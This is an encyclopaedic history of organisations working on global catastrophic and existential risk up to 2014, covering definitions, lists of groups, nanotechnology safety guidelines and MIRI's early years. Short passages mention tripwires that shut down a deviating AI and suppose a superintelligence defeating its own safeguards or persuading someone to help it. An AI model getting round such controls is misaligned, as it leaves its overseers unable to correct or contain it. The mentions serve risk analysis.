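# Organisations Studying Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Advanced Technology in 2014

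## What counts as an existential risk, and which organisations were on the lists of 2013 and 2014

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm humanity worldwide, such as a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a failure of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Governments, scientists and campaigners had worked on individual dangers of this kind since the first atomic bombs, but organisations that study them together are much newer. The best known in 2014 were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States. The closely related Machine Intelligence Research Institute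 (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, worked on AI. GiveWell (2014), an American charity evaluator looking for new causes to recommend to donors, estimated the combined budgets of all such groups at a few million dollars a year.

Much of the organisations' concern was about technologies that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field. Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of building objects atom by atom with programmable machines.

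### Definitions

Writers disagree widely about how severe a threat must be to count as a global catastrophic risk. In *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), notes by the charity GiveWell on a talk with an FHI research associate, Shulman says that some people apply the term to financial crises and to disasters that kill many people but only a small share of humanity. Stricter authors reserve it for threats that could kill a large part of humanity or disrupt industrial civilisation. GiveWell itself defines a global catastrophe as anything bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to extinction.

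The disagreement over existential risk is narrower. Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, distinguished two usages in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). One covers only threats that could cause the extinction of all humans. The broader one, which Baum attributed to Nick Bostrom, covers events that could greatly diminish the accomplishments of humanity and its descendants. Bostrom, the philosopher who ran FHI, had introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002.

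Bostrom's own definition is stricter than that paraphrase because it requires the loss to be permanent. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". A setback of several centuries would diminish humanity's accomplishments, but it does not qualify if humanity recovers. The 2002 definition, which Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces, already included the word "permanently", so either Baum or GiveWell's note-taker dropped that condition.

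Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", his term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a form that cannot be corrected and realises only a small part of the possible value, for instance if machines without conscious experience replaced people. In the fourth, humanity reaches maturity in a good form but then ruins its prospects. The last two classes depend on a judgement about what is valuable, as Bostrom concedes, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

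Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, used a similar definition. He drew up a list of organisations while preparing a report with Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation. Pamlin and Armstrong's *Global Challenges* (2015) uses the term "infinite impact" for either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. The idea came partly from Bostrom, and "infinite" was not meant mathematically. Their category also includes events that could cause a collapse first and an infinite impact later, so a pandemic or a nuclear war qualifies more easily.

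### A world war, a nuclear war and extinction

The Second World War was a global catastrophe by some definitions, as Baum noted, but it was not an existential one by any of them, because humanity survived and went on developing. Bostrom illustrates this with a graph of world population over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that Bostrom's scheme moves the worst violence in history into a less serious category, and that a genocide is by definition not an existential risk. This description is accurate. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and by severity, and he classes genocide as "crushing" in severity but only local in scope. The classification does not make a genocide less terrible for its victims, but it does affect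 priorities, because Bostrom also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

The definitions classify a nuclear war that leaves survivors differently. If only extinction counts, such a war is not existential. Under the broader usage that GiveWell recorded, it could well be, since a ruined civilisation has lost most of its accomplishments. Under Bostrom's definition, it depends on whether the survivors' descendants rebuild. He thinks one might expect them to, and that a plausible story of permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Shulman took a similar view. He thought outright extinction or permanent collapse unlikely even after a nuclear war, because a nuclear winter becomes less deadly with time, whereas a dangerous AI system would become more capable.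 He concluded that AI seemed to pose a larger existential risk than the other catastrophes did, although it got less attention than nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. This largely explains why people who started from Bostrom's definition cared so much about a technology that nobody had built. The reasoning is weakest on recovery, which both men put forward as an expectation. If recovery is less likely than they supposed, nuclear war ranks higher among existential risks.

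A war or plague that killed everyone next year would be an existential catastrophe, but not every extinction would be. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that an extinction at the end of the longest possible history would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision, which is why Bostrom's definition includes the word "premature". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, imagines that *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Our own species would then be gone, so if the term covered only extinction, this would count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom avoids this problem by referring to Earth-originating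 intelligent life instead of one biological species. However, he also allows that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe, which most people would not expect the term to cover.

The standard argument for treating extinction as a category of its own, and not just as the largest disaster, comes from a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. Bostrom calculates that a billion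 people living sustainably for a billion years makes at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. The comparison works only if people who never come to exist count as a loss, and some people reject this because a person who is never born cannot be harmed. On this view, which Shulman also mentioned to GiveWell, going from 99 to 100 per cent adds only the deaths of the remaining 1 per cent and perhaps the loss of the projects they cared about, so the difference between peace and 99 per cent is the greater one. Effective Altruism Concepts' *existential risks* records a milder objection, that people have a special responsibility to those now alive which they do not have to the unborn. Bostrom treats the equal value of existing and possible lives as a simplifying assumption, and he cites other grounds for concern, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that the human future is a shared project to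 which people owe some loyalty. These grounds make extinction very bad, but not obviously as bad as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, and the case for putting its prevention above every other good depends heavily on that number.

### Six lists of organisations

At least six lists of organisations in the field survive from 2013 and 2014. The longest is GCRI's directory of 17 July 2013, in which Barrett, Baum and colleagues (2013) described 131 organisations in one line each. Shulman and Baum each named a handful to GiveWell that autumn, and GiveWell published its own list in February 2014. Krakovna's Harvard slides, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, surveyed the field for the group that became the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The slides are undated, but they give 26 February 2014 as the date of CSER's first public lecture, which suggests they were made early that year. *The map of x-risk-preventing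 organizations, people and internet resources*, a later survey of the field, dates Armstrong's list to 2014.

| | Barrett and colleagues, July 2013 | Shulman to GiveWell, September 2013 | Baum to GiveWell, October 2013 | GiveWell, February 2014 | Krakovna, early 2014 | Armstrong, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for inclusion | Does some work on catastrophic risk | Identifies itself with existential risk | Works on cross-cutting issues | Aims to reduce catastrophic risks broadly | Focuses on existential risk | Works on several catastrophic risks |
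| Number named | 131 | 5, plus a second list of partial work | 6 | 7 | 4, plus 6 in lesser groups | 19 |
| FHI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSER | Yes, as "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GCRI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | "Less active" | Yes |
| IEET | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
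| Global Challenges Foundation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | Yes | Partial work | Yes | Separately, as a funder | No | Yes |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Yes | Partial work | No | No | No | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists | Yes | No | No | No | "Less focused" | Yes |
| Foresight Institute | Yes | No | No | No | "Less focused" | No |

FHI, CSER and GCRI are on all six lists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists drew on few people. Shulman and Armstrong both worked at FHI. Baum ran GCRI and helped compile its directory. GiveWell called its inquiry cursory and said it consisted mainly of the conversations with Shulman and Baum. Its list of seven includes every organisation that either man named except the Skoll fund, which GiveWell described separately as a grant-maker. CSER was also listed partly for its promise.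 In September 2013 it had a board, one employee, shared with FHI, and some grant applications.

Baum's and Armstrong's lists both omit MIRI. Neither list gives a reason, but the likely one is that MIRI worked on AI and so did not meet either man's criterion. Baum was naming bodies that worked on cross-cutting issues, by which he meant strategic questions such as which risks should get resources. Armstrong was naming bodies that worked on more than one catastrophic risk. Baum can hardly have overlooked MIRI, since it appears in the directory that he and his colleagues had published eleven weeks earlier, which had the much looser criterion that a body did some work on the subject. Shulman and Krakovna were naming organisations concerned with existential risk, and a body devoted to making AGI safe qualifies even if it does not work on other dangers. GiveWell included MIRI too, although it said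 that it was looking for groups that address catastrophic risks as a whole and not one particular type. Presumably MIRI came in with Shulman's names.

The other large difference between the lists is whether and how they include organisations that did only some of their work on these risks. Barrett and colleagues counted any organisation that did some, so their directory includes the US Department of Defense, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Norwegian seed vault on Svalbard as well as FHI. Armstrong's nineteen organisations include the Brookings Institution, the Council on Foreign Relations and the consultancy Towers Watson. Shulman put such organisations in a second list, along with individuals such as the judge Richard Posner, who had written a book on catastrophes, and the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Krakovna included the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Federation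 of American Scientists, both of which worked on nuclear weapons and global warming, but marked them as less focused.

Armstrong's test is also looser than Baum's. A think tank with one programme on nuclear proliferation and another on climate change meets Armstrong's test because it works on several risks, but it meets Baum's only if somebody there asks how the two risks compare or how one affects the other. Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that many groups worked on climate change and pandemics, but very few of them considered the most extreme outcomes, and fewer still looked at the links between different risks.

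None of the six lists is complete, and inclusion does not indicate quality. Armstrong warned that listing an organisation was not necessarily an endorsement. The Lifeboat Foundation is on every list except Shulman's, yet Krakovna dismissed its recent papers as few and irrelevant. Coverage outside the United States was also thin. When GCRI announced the first edition of its directory, it said that most of the 117 entries were in the United States and that it expected to have missed many elsewhere. The figure of 131 is therefore a minimum for the number of organisations with some involvement, and a poor guide to how many people were thinking about global catastrophic risks.

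### Cross-cutting, single-risk and funding bodies

What an organisation does is a better basis for sorting than who happened to list it. Cross-cutting organisations study catastrophic risks as a class, or compare several of them. In 2014 these were the main ones:

- FHI, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005.
- GCRI, a think tank without a central office, which Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011.
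- CSER, which the programmer Jaan Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded at Cambridge in 2012.
- The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation that Baum described in October 2013 as recently founded.
- FLI, which Krakovna's slides sketched as a hub on the American East Coast for advocacy and conferences as well as research, and which was too new to be on anyone's list.
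- IEET, a think tank on the ethics of emerging technologies, for which existential risk was one category among others.
- The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that encourages scientific progress and tries to guard against its dangers.

Single-risk organisations work on one danger or one technology. One is MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and which in 2014 was trying to work out how to build a provably safe AGI. Another is the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology while trying to reduce its risks. Most of the bodies in GCRI's directory also belong in this category, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the B612 Foundation, which worked on asteroids. The danger can be of any size, and if Shulman was right about AI, a single-risk organisation was working on the largest existential risk.

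A few older organisations fall between those that study a single risk and those that study several. By 2013 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, covered climate change and the life sciences as well as nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also worked on biological and chemical weapons. Both dealt with several dangers, but comparing those dangers was not their main work, and they have more in common with the single-risk organisations than with FHI or GCRI.

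Among funders, the Skoll Global Threats Fund made grants mainly on climate change, with some for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a much less prominent philanthropy, supported groups working specifically on existential risk. In 2013, Shulman knew of no major philanthropist who gave in this area out of a strong concern for future generations. He thought donors might be holding back because they lacked recommendations they trusted, and that many would be interested in giving if GiveWell made one. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) describes the charity and its partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as exploring whether to enter the field.

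## Older organisations concerned with nuclear weapons, biology and nanotechnology, 1945 to 2009

Scientists who had built the atomic bomb were campaigning about its dangers sixty years before FHI opened. Their organisations were still working in 2014, alongside newer and much richer ones that dealt with nuclear materials and epidemics. Other organisations grew out of enthusiasm for technologies that nobody had yet built, above all molecular nanotechnology, and some of their members tried to work out how to make such a technology safe.

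| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 1945 | Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago | Magazine, Doomsday Clock |
| Federation of American Scientists | 1945 | Manhattan Project scientists | Research and policy advice |
| Pugwash Conferences | 1957 | Bertrand Russell, Joseph Rotblat | Private meetings of scientists |
| JASON | 1960 | American academic physicists | Studies for the US government |
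| Union of Concerned Scientists | 1969 | Staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Research and advocacy |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Christine Peterson, K. Eric Drexler | Conferences, prizes, guidelines |
| UPMC Center for Health Security | 1998, at Johns Hopkins University | D. A. Henderson | Research, crisis exercises |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2001 | Ted Turner, Sam Nunn | Research, advocacy, practical projects |
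| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | Mike Treder, Chris Phoenix | Papers and essays |
| Lifeboat Foundation | 2002 | Eric Klien | Volunteer advisory boards |
| IEET | 2004 | Nick Bostrom, James Hughes | Essays and conferences |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | 2009 | Jeff Skoll | Grants |

### The Bulletin and the Doomsday Clock

Some members of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, tried to prevent its use on a city. In June 1945 Leo Szilard, James Franck and several colleagues asked the US government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area first, and nearly 70 people on the project later signed another petition. Neither had any effect. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, Szilard and other scientists had by September formed the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to inform the public about man-made threats.

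The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight stood for nuclear war, and she chose the position partly because it looked good. Until 1973 the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands himself after talking to scientists and policy experts. Since his death the Science and Security Board has set the time. Its members meet twice a year and consult a Board of Sponsors, which in 2014 included 18 Nobel laureates. They use no formula, and Rachel Bronson, a later president of the Bulletin, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody gets the time by feeding data into a computer.

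The setting is therefore a panel's judgement, not an estimate of probability. The starting point was partly a design choice, so "five minutes" means nothing by itself and only the moves are informative. Even the moves are hard to compare across decades. In 1953, when the hands stood at two minutes after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, the danger was a nuclear exchange. Since 2007 the board has also considered climate change. Bronson conceded that midnight is much harder to define for the climate, since the worst effects might arrive years after a tipping point.

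In January 2014 the Bulletin's board left the Doomsday Clock at five minutes to midnight, where it had stood for two years. The decision followed a symposium in Washington the previous November, and the board addressed its reasons to the United Nations Secretary-General and the Security Council (Mecklin, 2014). *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014) sets out those reasons. There was some good news on nuclear weapons. Iran had accepted an interim agreement on its nuclear programme, and President Obama had proposed cutting the American and Russian limits on deployed strategic warheads from 1,550 to 1,000 each. But India and Pakistan were enlarging their arsenals, China was reportedly doing so slowly, North Korea had carried out another test, and Obama had called off a summit with Vladimir Putin after Russia offered asylum to Edward Snowden. Renewable energy was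 getting cheaper, but global efforts to limit carbon dioxide emissions had largely stalled.

The board did not explain how it weighed these developments or why it set the Clock at five minutes to midnight. A year later it moved the hands to three minutes, according to Our World's *Climate and Nuclear Arms Pushing World Closer to Doomsday*. The recommendations in the 2014 statement were more exact than the Clock. The board asked the United States and Russia to resume negotiations, lower the alert levels of their weapons and scrap destabilising missile defences. It also called for new rules and institutions to manage emerging technology.

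The board's statement never mentions AI by name, and comes closest to discussing it in the passage on emerging technology. The board's members worried about cyber weapons and "killer robots", and warned that someone might program sophisticated robots to hunt and kill people. They also noted that the fastest computer of 2013, China's Tianhe-2, had reached 33.86 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second). They thought computing power mattered because it accelerated other technologies that people could misuse, such as bioengineering. The statement does not discuss MIRI's main fear, a machine that does harm in pursuit of its own goals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) later counted AI among the subjects of its four main areas of coverage.

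### Other scientists' organisations

The Federation of American Scientists came out of the same movement as the Bulletin but worked more like a think tank. It was best known for estimating how many nuclear weapons each country had. Its analysts Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris published these estimates in the Bulletin as the "Nuclear Notebook". Governments keep most of these figures secret, so the estimates gave outsiders numbers to use in debate.

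The Union of Concerned Scientists did more campaigning. It had long worked on accidental nuclear war, a problem described in a later Future of Life Institute article, *Forget the Cold War*. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. After the warning system had detected it and staff had ruled out a false alarm, of which there have been many, the president would have around ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles in response. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union pointed out that having so little time makes a mistaken launch more likely, and that cyber attacks add a new and unknown danger. The Bulletin's board wanted lower alert levels for the same reason.

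Pugwash is named after the Nova Scotia village where it held its first conference. Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project before it ended, and he and Russell wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to talk privately, as individuals rather than as government delegates. Private meetings produce little public output, so their influence is hard to measure. By 2013, according to Barrett and colleagues, Pugwash dealt with threats from science and technology in general, with nuclear weapons as the leading example.

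Unlike the other organisations in this section, JASON advises the American defence establishment instead of trying to restrain it from outside. Krakovna listed it for reports such as "Rare Events" and "Opportunities at the Intersection of Nanoscience, Biology and Computation". The titles are close to FHI's interests, but JASON's questions come largely from its clients, not from its members' worries about humanity, so Krakovna's description of the group as "less focused" is fair.

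The older organisations paid almost no attention to advanced AI. Only four of the 131 one-line descriptions in the directory by Barrett and colleagues mention artificial intelligence: MIRI, the Lifeboat Foundation, Leverage Research and the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies. This count understates the interest in AI, since FHI's description does not mention it either. Still, none of the descriptions of organisations founded by nuclear scientists mentions it.

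### Nuclear materials, epidemics and the Skoll fund

The Nuclear Threat Initiative was founded by Turner, who had made his fortune in cable television, and Nunn, who had spent 24 years in the US Senate and helped there to create the programme that secured and dismantled Soviet weapons after the Cold War. The Initiative studied nuclear materials as closely as the Federation studied warheads. In 2014 the Bulletin's board relied on one of the Initiative's reports for the finding that seven countries had made significant progress since 2012 in reducing their stocks of weapons-usable material.

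The UPMC Center for Health Security, which took its later name from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, was a comparable organisation for biology. D. A. Henderson, its director in 2001, had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. That year the centre helped to run Dark Winter, an exercise in which former officials played the American government during a smallpox attack, with Sam Nunn as president. The players ran short of vaccine and lost control of the outbreak. Such an exercise can show which decisions officials are unprepared to make, but not how likely an attack is, and its results depend on how fast the designers assume the disease spreads.

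The Global Threats Fund of Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, made grants of roughly $10 million in 2011, according to GiveWell, more than the combined budgets of all the cross-cutting groups.

These three organisations dealt with dangers that everyone could recognise, which helped them both raise money and measure progress. They could show donors that something had changed by counting stocks of uranium, vaccine doses or countries with better security. No comparable measure existed for research on a machine that might arrive in several decades. GiveWell's researchers wrote that they did not have a strong understanding of how more money for the cross-cutting groups would reduce risk, or of those groups' track record.

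### The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology

Drexler, an American engineer, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He proposed that molecular nanotechnology could build almost anything using molecule-sized machines he called assemblers. The book also introduced the field's best-known danger scenario, the "gray goo problem", in which assemblers that copy themselves escape and consume the living world. Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to advance the book's ideas. The institute says in its own history that the gray goo scenario kept many scientists from taking Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible or to have people expect medical marvels they had no idea how to build.

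The institute worked mainly by bringing researchers together. It held its first conference in 1989 and has awarded Feynman Prizes, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, since 1993. One early winner was the chemist Nadrian Seeman, who built cubes and other shapes out of DNA. In 1996 the institute created a Grand Prize of $250,000 for anyone who could demonstrate both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had claimed it twenty years later.

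Foresight's main product on safety was a set of guidelines, drafted at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the technologist Neil Jacobstein. They were still debating whether the text was ready when Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* in April 2000 on the dangers of self-replicating technologies. Joy proposed giving up their development. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) records that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined his call for a moratorium. The Foresight group disagreed, but invited Joy to a discussion that May and adopted his suggestion that developers should have to carry insurance.

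The most important rule in the version that the Foresight Institute published in 2000 is that an artificial replicator must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could meet it in several ways:

- They could make the device depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve outside the factory.
- They could keep the building instructions out of the device and broadcast them to it, so that copying would stop when the signal stopped.
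- They could program an expiry date into each device and make replicating systems keep a record of what they had done.
- Where a device had to carry its own blueprint, they could encrypt it.

The encryption rule is meant to stop replicators from evolving. Living things evolve because an error in copying a genome often leaves an organism that still works, and occasionally one that works better. With suitable encryption, one wrong digit turns the decrypted plan into nonsense, so the faulty copy cannot build anything and natural selection has no working variants to act on. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) supported an early version of the guidelines and covered the engineering in much more detail, describing 137 design properties of replicators, each of which could serve as a point of control.

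Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004 that manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, because specialised tools fixed in a factory would be simpler, more efficient and safer. Jacobstein (2006) accepted this in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*. He reserved the term "autonomous replicator" for a device that contains both the machinery to copy itself and the instructions for doing so. A machine removed from a nanotechnology factory would lack these and be as harmless as a light bulb out of its socket. The remaining dangers were mostly deliberate ones, namely cheap and plentiful weapons, and terrorists who might build an autonomous replicator. Jacobstein proposed an "immune system" of defensive devices against such replicators, but admitted that a skilled attacker might turn it against its owners.

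The guidelines argue against banning the technology because a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can guard, whereas molecular nanotechnology would need mainly carbon. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a ban, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines, since people who would break a treaty would not follow a code of good practice either. Jacobstein granted that a determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, so he wanted monitoring and defences as well. His case for self-regulation is strongest for accidents, which developers themselves want to avoid.

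He cited as a precedent the rules on recombinant DNA that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. The comparison makes the Foresight guidelines look stronger than they were. The NIH was a major funder of biology, whereas the Foresight Institute controlled no large research budget. Jacobstein also reported that the institute's open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines harder for others to accept. The experiments the NIH regulated were already possible, but nobody had built a molecular replicator by 2014, so nobody had tested the Foresight rules on one.

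In 2014 the Foresight Institute was spending most of its effort on promoting nanotechnology. Its *17th Foresight Conference* lists talks on materials, electronics, energy and biotechnology for a meeting in Palo Alto that February. The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology for Developing Countries* describes a workshop, held alongside the conference, on getting useful products to poor countries. These subjects were worthwhile but had little to do with catastrophic risk.

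Drexler had considered AI from the start, mostly as an aid to nanotechnology. *Engines of Creation* discusses machines that would automate scientific inquiry and engineering design, and so work out which arrangements of atoms were worth building. He left open whether such machines would be conscious. The institute's history, written in or after 2016, gives artificial general intelligence a central place beside advanced nanotechnology, but by then AI was much more prominent than in 1986.

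### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the Lifeboat Foundation and IEET

Treder and Phoenix set up the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology because they thought politics was a greater problem than gray goo. Treder explained on IEET's site that "responsible" meant preventing a new arms race, keeping any one country, bloc or corporation from monopolising the technology, sharing its benefits widely and attending to its effects on the environment. Their central argument was about how fast nanofactories could multiply. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an online essay, cites their example of a nanofactory that takes 24 hours to build another. If every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand after ten days and a billion after thirty. A government that waited for the first one to appear would have almost no time to make rules or negotiate a treaty, and a country that built one a month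 before its rivals could have an enormous military lead. The arithmetic is correct, but growth would be considerably slower if raw materials, energy or space ran short, or if the design needed corrections.

Krakovna classed the Center as "less active" in early 2014, and its record supports her. People still cited it for work from the years after its founding: a 2003 paper on the economic effects of unlimited production, the article that Phoenix wrote with Drexler in 2004, and a chapter in the book *Nanoethics* a few years later. Treder had meanwhile become a fellow of IEET. The Center's website was working in July 2013, when Barrett and colleagues checked their links, but that does not show that the Center was still active.

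Krakovna gave the Lifeboat Foundation the same label, but that verdict needs more qualification. She seems right to dismiss its papers, but research papers were never its main product. Klien recruited large numbers of scientists, writers and business people to unpaid advisory boards, published their articles online and sketched defensive programmes that he called "shields". The most developed was NanoShield, a 2006 proposal by Robert Freitas and Michael Vassar for a worldwide defence against runaway replicators, similar to the immune system that Jacobstein had in mind. The foundation also had an AIShield, meant to guard against unfriendly AI, so it had listed AI as a danger well before 2014. It had no laboratory or engineering staff that could build any of these shields, and its long list of advisers is weak evidence of how much work they did. The foundation counts as cross-cutting because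 of its aims, but Krakovna's low opinion is a better guide to its output.

IEET was more a forum than a research group. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded it a year before Bostrom opened FHI, and its writers mostly discussed the ethics of prospects such as human enhancement and longer lives. It took no single position on AI. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued on its site in 2012 that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also understand that "make people happy" does not mean putting everybody on a dopamine drip. The usual reply, on which MIRI's programme depends, is that a machine could understand what people meant without having that as its goal.

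### What the newer institutes borrowed and what they found lacking

The older bodies and the new institutes knew little of each other. GCRI's first directory, published in December 2012, left out the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. GCRI's *Organization Directory Updates* shows that Baum and his colleague Grant Wilson added it the following year, together with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Baum wrote that he used the directory to rebut the idea that global catastrophic risk was a fringe topic that nobody cared about. The directory does show that people cared about the dangers, but it is weaker evidence of interest in the subject as Baum defined it, since someone can campaign against British nuclear weapons without having any view about asteroids or the survival of the species.

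The newcomers took mainly practical lessons from the scientists' movement. GCRI's researchers studied inadvertent nuclear war, a subject the Union of Concerned Scientists already knew well. CSER planned workshops to bring together experts from different fields and from industry, much as Pugwash had done with scientists from different countries. The new field had no equivalent yet of the Bulletin's magazine. Turchin, who drew a map of the organisations a few years later, complained that they had no journal, encyclopaedia or common forum, and that the small ones courted FHI and MIRI while ignoring one another.

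The main gap in the older work was comparison between risks. The Clock combines nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies in one setting, so a donor cannot use it to decide which of them most deserves additional funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the UPMC center were not responsible for assessing whether a pandemic was more likely than a nuclear war to end civilisation permanently. FHI and GCRI took on such questions, but in doing so they gave up much of the older groups' advantage, which was detailed knowledge of real weapons and diseases.

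The Foresight Institute's influence came more from its ideas. Drexler had argued that competition between companies and armies would eventually produce any powerful technology that the laws of physics allow, and that local bans would only drive the work elsewhere. On this view, it is sensible to design safeguards before the technology arrives and hope that responsible people build it first. Much of the early thinking about AGI followed the same lines. But the technical safeguards in the guidelines do not carry over easily to AGI, because they assume a device that does not try to defeat its own safeguards, and the only clever opponent they consider is a human attacker. A replicator designed to need a particular vitamin stops without it, whereas a superintelligence might work out how to make the vitamin or persuade somebody to supply it.

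The two subjects were also directly connected. The Foresight Institute opened its blog, Nanodot, in May 2000. The first post announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, on how to build a machine that could understand and rewrite its own source code.

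## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2000 to 2014: mathematics for safe AI

Two months after that post, on 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Futurists use "singularity" for the point when machines become cleverer than people and progress becomes too fast to predict. The institute meant to bring this about. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In an announcement that survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a self-rewriting program like the one in his paper, and that this would grow into the first machine to surpass human intelligence.

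### From building AI to warning about it

At first Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be good without special effort, because it would be clever enough to work out what was right and would then do it. He therefore thought that building one quickly was the best thing anyone could do. Yudkowsky (2001) had already moved away from this view in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He still expected to build a superintelligence, but he now treated its benevolence as something to be designed, since an AI need not share human psychology and its programmers would decide many of the differences.

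In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky looked back on these years and explained why he became more cautious. He had realised that, given the means to carry out his early plans, he might have killed everybody, and that good intentions would have made no difference. He compared himself to a man about to step on ground that might be mined. The only rule that would have saved him was to stay where he was until he knew the ground was safe, however good the arguments for moving. One commenter on the essay thought it risky in practice to insist on an extremely robust solution before starting to build, the obvious danger being that somebody less careful finishes first.

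From about 2005 the institute worked mainly on persuading people that AI posed a danger. In 2006 it began holding the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays on clear thinking, which became the core of the website LessWrong. He hoped that people who reasoned better would also see the danger of AI. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which Jaan Tallinn, later a founder of CSER, defended the Summit as a way to spread these ideas. Tallinn also wanted research that would make AGI safer to develop, though there was little of it at the time. One example was "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it departed from its expected behaviour.

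### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky, the other party to that exchange, ran GiveWell with a colleague. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would probably increase the risk of extinction.

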